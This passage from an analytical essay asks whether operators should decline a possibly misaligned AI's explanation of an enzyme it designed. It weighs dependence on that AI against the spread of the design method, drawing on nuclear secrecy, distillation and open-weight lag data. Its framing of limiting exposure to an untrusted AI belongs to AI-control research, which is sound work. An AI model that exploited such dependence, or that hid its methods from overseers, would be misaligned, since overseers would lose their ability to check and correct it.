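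Biologists use *directed evolution* to improve enzymes that come without explanations. They usually start with a natural enzyme, make random changes to its amino acids, test thousands of variants, keep the best and repeat. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

This is probably the operators' best hope of revising the enzyme themselves. It is slower than flipping, because most random changes to an enzyme do nothing or make it worse, and the operators can find out which only by testing them in a laboratory. If the present enzyme breaks down a little of the new pollutant, biologists can often improve on that, but if it has no effect, they have nothing to select. The operators could test the enzyme on likely future pollutants now to find out which ones they could handle alone.

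Like Kauers and Moosbauer, the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves were already among the world's top experts in their field. That expertise helped them get something useful out of a machine's unexplained work, but most treatment plants don't employ anyone at that level.

### Losing a skill through disuse

People who can take over a product today may be unable to in ten years if an AI does the work in the meantime. A study of doctors provides some evidence of how quickly this can happen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor performs a colonoscopy.

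After the AI arrived, the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those from the first three months with colonoscopies from the three months before. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

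A drop of 6 percentage points in a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but it may not have. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, so the patients examined without it in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The doctors may also have been busier. Spotting growths on a screen is a quick visual skill, and the ability to redesign an enzyme may fade at a different rate.

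*The Enrichment Paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how such losses might build up as people hand more work to AI. In the model, people need practice to learn, forget what they don't use, and learn more slowly when they have less skill to build on. As they delegate more, their skill declines gradually at first, but past a threshold it collapses and is very hard to rebuild. The threshold follows from the assumptions about learning and forgetting, so the model is a reason to look for such a collapse but can't show that one will happen. Still, the assumptions are plausible, and the students at Victoria who relied on AI more as they understood less may have been in an early stage of the same process.

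In the model, people keep much of their skill if they do a share of the work unaided. The operators could apply this by having their own staff, not only a second AI, adapt the enzyme to a practice pollutant each year.

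## Whether withholding the explanation keeps the knowledge from spreading

The operators become more dependent on the maker when they refuse the explanation. Refusing it is useful only if this keeps the design method from people who would misuse it. A poisoner could still study the enzyme, learn the method from someone who has it, or ask a different AI. The easier these routes are, the less the refusal reduces the hazard.

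### What people can learn from the product itself

In 2005 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which protects the centrifuge technology their companies use to enrich uranium. According to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), the treaty classifies documents and drawings, and also information "incorporated in centrifuge plant equipment and components". The four governments evidently assumed that a skilled engineer could learn secrets from the machine as well as from the drawings.

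AI is making some kinds of products much easier to study. For example, a security patch shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backward from published Firefox patches. It produced working attacks on the flaws for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the patches.

An expert can probably learn much less from an enzyme's sequence. It shows which amino acids the maker chose, but not which ones it rejected or why. To recover the general method from one enzyme, a poisoner would have to work out rules that apply to proteins the maker never showed anyone. A leaked set of 60 variants would give them a better chance.

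Studying a product also takes expertise, which Kauers and Moosbauer had when they improved on AlphaTensor's result.

### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco designs

Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded the uranium enrichment company Urenco in 1971. A few years later A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch contractors, stole centrifuge know-how. Secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used it. Hibbs and Rengifo add that agents working for Iraq also stole Urenco technology.

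Pakistan got the centrifuge know-how through a person who had access to it at work. Urenco had not sold Pakistan a centrifuge or explained one to Pakistani officials. The governments now keep the know-how even from the companies that run the enrichment plants, and share only limited details with some regulators and with people who build the centrifuges.

Operators who take only the sequence are better protected against this kind of theft than Urenco was, because no engineer at the plant has the explanation to pass on to a thief. The thief would have to steal the AI's weights or get access to the AI. If the operators gave the explanation to a national laboratory, they would have to worry about its staff leaking it.

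### Skills that nobody has written down

Someone who steals complete drawings of a device may still be unable to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing these weapons depends on *tacit knowledge*, practised skill that people can't fully pass on in words, equations or diagrams. They drew on the history of the weapons' spread and on designers' recollections.

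The two sociologists also wrote about the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos for The Independent. Physicists at first expected the design work to be easy, so Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have the old documents, but its work would partly resemble inventing them for the first time.

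An American experiment from the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build the device, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is in the engineering needed to turn a sound idea into a working device.

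The United States later had trouble making part of one of its own weapons. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The agency needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed* quotes the Government Accountability Office's finding that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

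Experts had to search through old records. The agency missed its September 2007 target for finishing the first refurbished warhead, and the trouble with Fogbank led to $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objects to blaming this on lost expertise and says the audit showed terrible management. The audit, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), gives that view some support, because NNSA had a plan for dealing with the risk and failed to carry it out. But better managers would still have had to recover a lost process, even if they had started sooner.

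NNSA did learn to make Fogbank again, but it had money, laboratories and some surviving records, and its own people had made the material before. A small group with a stolen document would have only the document.

Because some of the knowledge is tacit, a written explanation is less dangerous than it looks. It is also less useful to the operators because, as Naur argued about programs, reading an explanation doesn't give the reader the skill.

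AI may weaken this barrier on the computer side of the work, since a person can ask a model to apply a method instead of learning to apply it.

### Training one AI on another's answers

A poisoner doesn't need the operators' explanation if another AI will design the toxin. Companies can give a new AI some of a stronger model's skills by training it on that model's outputs, which is called *distillation*.

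On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that the companies have made millions of requests since at least late 2024 and spread them across accounts and platforms to avoid detection. The agencies say Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

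The agencies acknowledge that companies also distil models for legitimate purposes. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

A project may need few answers, as one of those documents shows. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's models further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that developers can keep the answer to one expensive query and use it repeatedly.

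Operators who withhold an explanation do not prevent other companies from training models on the finished products. A company could collect several thousand enzymes designed by the AI system, pair each with the pollutant it breaks down, and train its own model on the pairs. That model might learn to design new enzymes even if the AI system had never explained one and nobody at the company understood the method. Explanations would probably be better training material, but a model can learn some of the know-how from finished products if there are enough of them.

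AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful computers. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors.

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that the hardest skills may spread last. A joint evaluation by British and American government testers, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model did significantly worse than the newest leading models at developing attacks on software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain the shortfall.

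### How many months secrecy buys

Withholding the explanation no longer keeps the method from spreading once another system can explain it to anyone who asks. The best available guide to when that might happen is how far *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the leading closed models.

Leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. In October, Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to seven months. Across a broader mix of abilities, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, while CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind.

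The newest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is lower. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model had reached a score that a closed model first achieved 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag also depends on the test. Using results from 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers trained their models on the public questions or similar ones.

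None of these figures measures enzyme design, and AISI warns against applying its own to other fields. The real delay could be longer if an unreleased model designed the enzyme, since the studies generally count from a closed model's release. It could be shorter if academic researchers publish a specialised tool first.

Suppose that circulating the method would create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Keeping it secret for thirty years would avoid about a 3% chance of catastrophe. Keeping it secret for seven months would avoid about a 0.06% chance, or one-fiftieth as much.

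A seven-month lag can matter more if people use it well. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare before everyone else gets similar abilities without the same safeguards. But that preparation would help much more against software flaws than against a new toxin.

### Withholding helps most where dependence is worst

If an expert can work out the design method from the enzyme, the operators can hire one and will depend less on the AI that made it. But a poisoner with similar expertise can work it out too, so refusing the explanation gave the operators little protection. If nobody can work it out, the method stays secret, but the operators have to return to the AI for every revision. The literature on nuclear secrecy and distillation doesn't make this connection for untrusted AI, but it follows from considering dependence and the spread of knowledge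 together.

Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe that the explanation would add if nobody could get the method in any other way. Let *a* be the chance that a poisoner does get it in another way. The extra queries add an exposure *e* if the operators can't make revisions themselves, and *u* is the chance that they find out how to. Then

hazard avoided = *h* (1 − *a*)

added exposure = *e* (1 − *u*)

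If *a* and *u* are equal, the method's difficulty changes both sides in the same proportion, so withholding is worthwhile whenever *h* is larger than *e*, however hard the method is to recover. The difficulty still determines how much the operators gain. The table uses an illustrative *h* of 0.05 and the *e* of 0.031 from the earlier example with 20 queries.

| Operators' chance of working it out | Poisoner's chance of getting it | Hazard avoided | Added exposure | Net gain from withholding |
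|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.028 | −0.018 |

When both sides have a 10 percent chance, the operators depend heavily on the maker, and they gain more than four times as much from withholding as when both have an 80 percent chance. So they benefit most from secrecy when they are most dependent. But if *h* were 0.02, withholding would be a mistake at any level of difficulty, and the worst mistake where the method was hardest to recover.

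A second AI could help the operators and a poisoner in much the same way. If the enzyme needs its first revision after three years, and an open-weight model can design such enzymes after seven months, the operators may never have to return to the maker, but a poisoner could use the same model.

But the operators would be more careful than a poisoner about which model they used. They are avoiding the maker because it may be misaligned, and a model trained on the maker's outputs might share its faults. A poisoner who tests a few designs and discards the failures has less reason to worry about those faults. The operators could then end up in the worst row of the table, where the knowledge has already spread and they still depend on the maker.

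### When defenders have resources that attackers lack

The operators are best off when they can recover the method and a poisoner can't, which is possible if recovery takes a large laboratory. NNSA could afford a $69 million overrun to get Fogbank back, and a government could pay biologists to make and test thousands of enzymes until they understood what the maker had done. A small group couldn't afford that, and would attract attention if it tried.

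If the operators have an 80 percent chance and the poisoner has 10 percent, withholding is worthwhile when *h* exceeds about 0.007, compared with 0.031 when their chances are equal. The operators should therefore find out whether a public laboratory would take on the work before deciding what to ask the maker for.

This advantage may not last. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, and attackers can afford that as easily as defenders can.

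The attacker can also have the advantage. An attacker may need something that works only once, whereas the operators need an enzyme that works for months in a river, produces harmless by-products and satisfies a regulator.

### Repairs that need only local knowledge

For some revisions, the operators don't need the general method, only knowledge of which parts of their enzyme tolerate changes.

People given an enzyme without an explanation could ask its maker for notes on how changes would affect it, or find out by testing them. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes, since each position could hold any of 19 others. Biologists can make and measure thousands of these variants in one experiment using *deep mutational scanning*. The results show how changes affect that one protein but don't provide a method for designing new ones.

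Local knowledge lets the operators make fewer queries while the general method stays secret, so secrecy need not make them dependent. If they could make 15 of their 19 revisions from such a map, they would query the maker five times instead of 20. The added exposure would fall from 0.031 to about 0.008, and the hazard avoided would stay nearly the same.

How often this works depends on which revisions are needed. Two changes together can have an effect that neither has alone, and the same enzyme has about 16 million possible pairs of changes, far too many for most laboratories to test. The map might well be enough to adapt the enzyme to a colder winter. Adapting it to a chemical from a different family might require ten changes at once, and the operators would need the design method or another answer from the maker.
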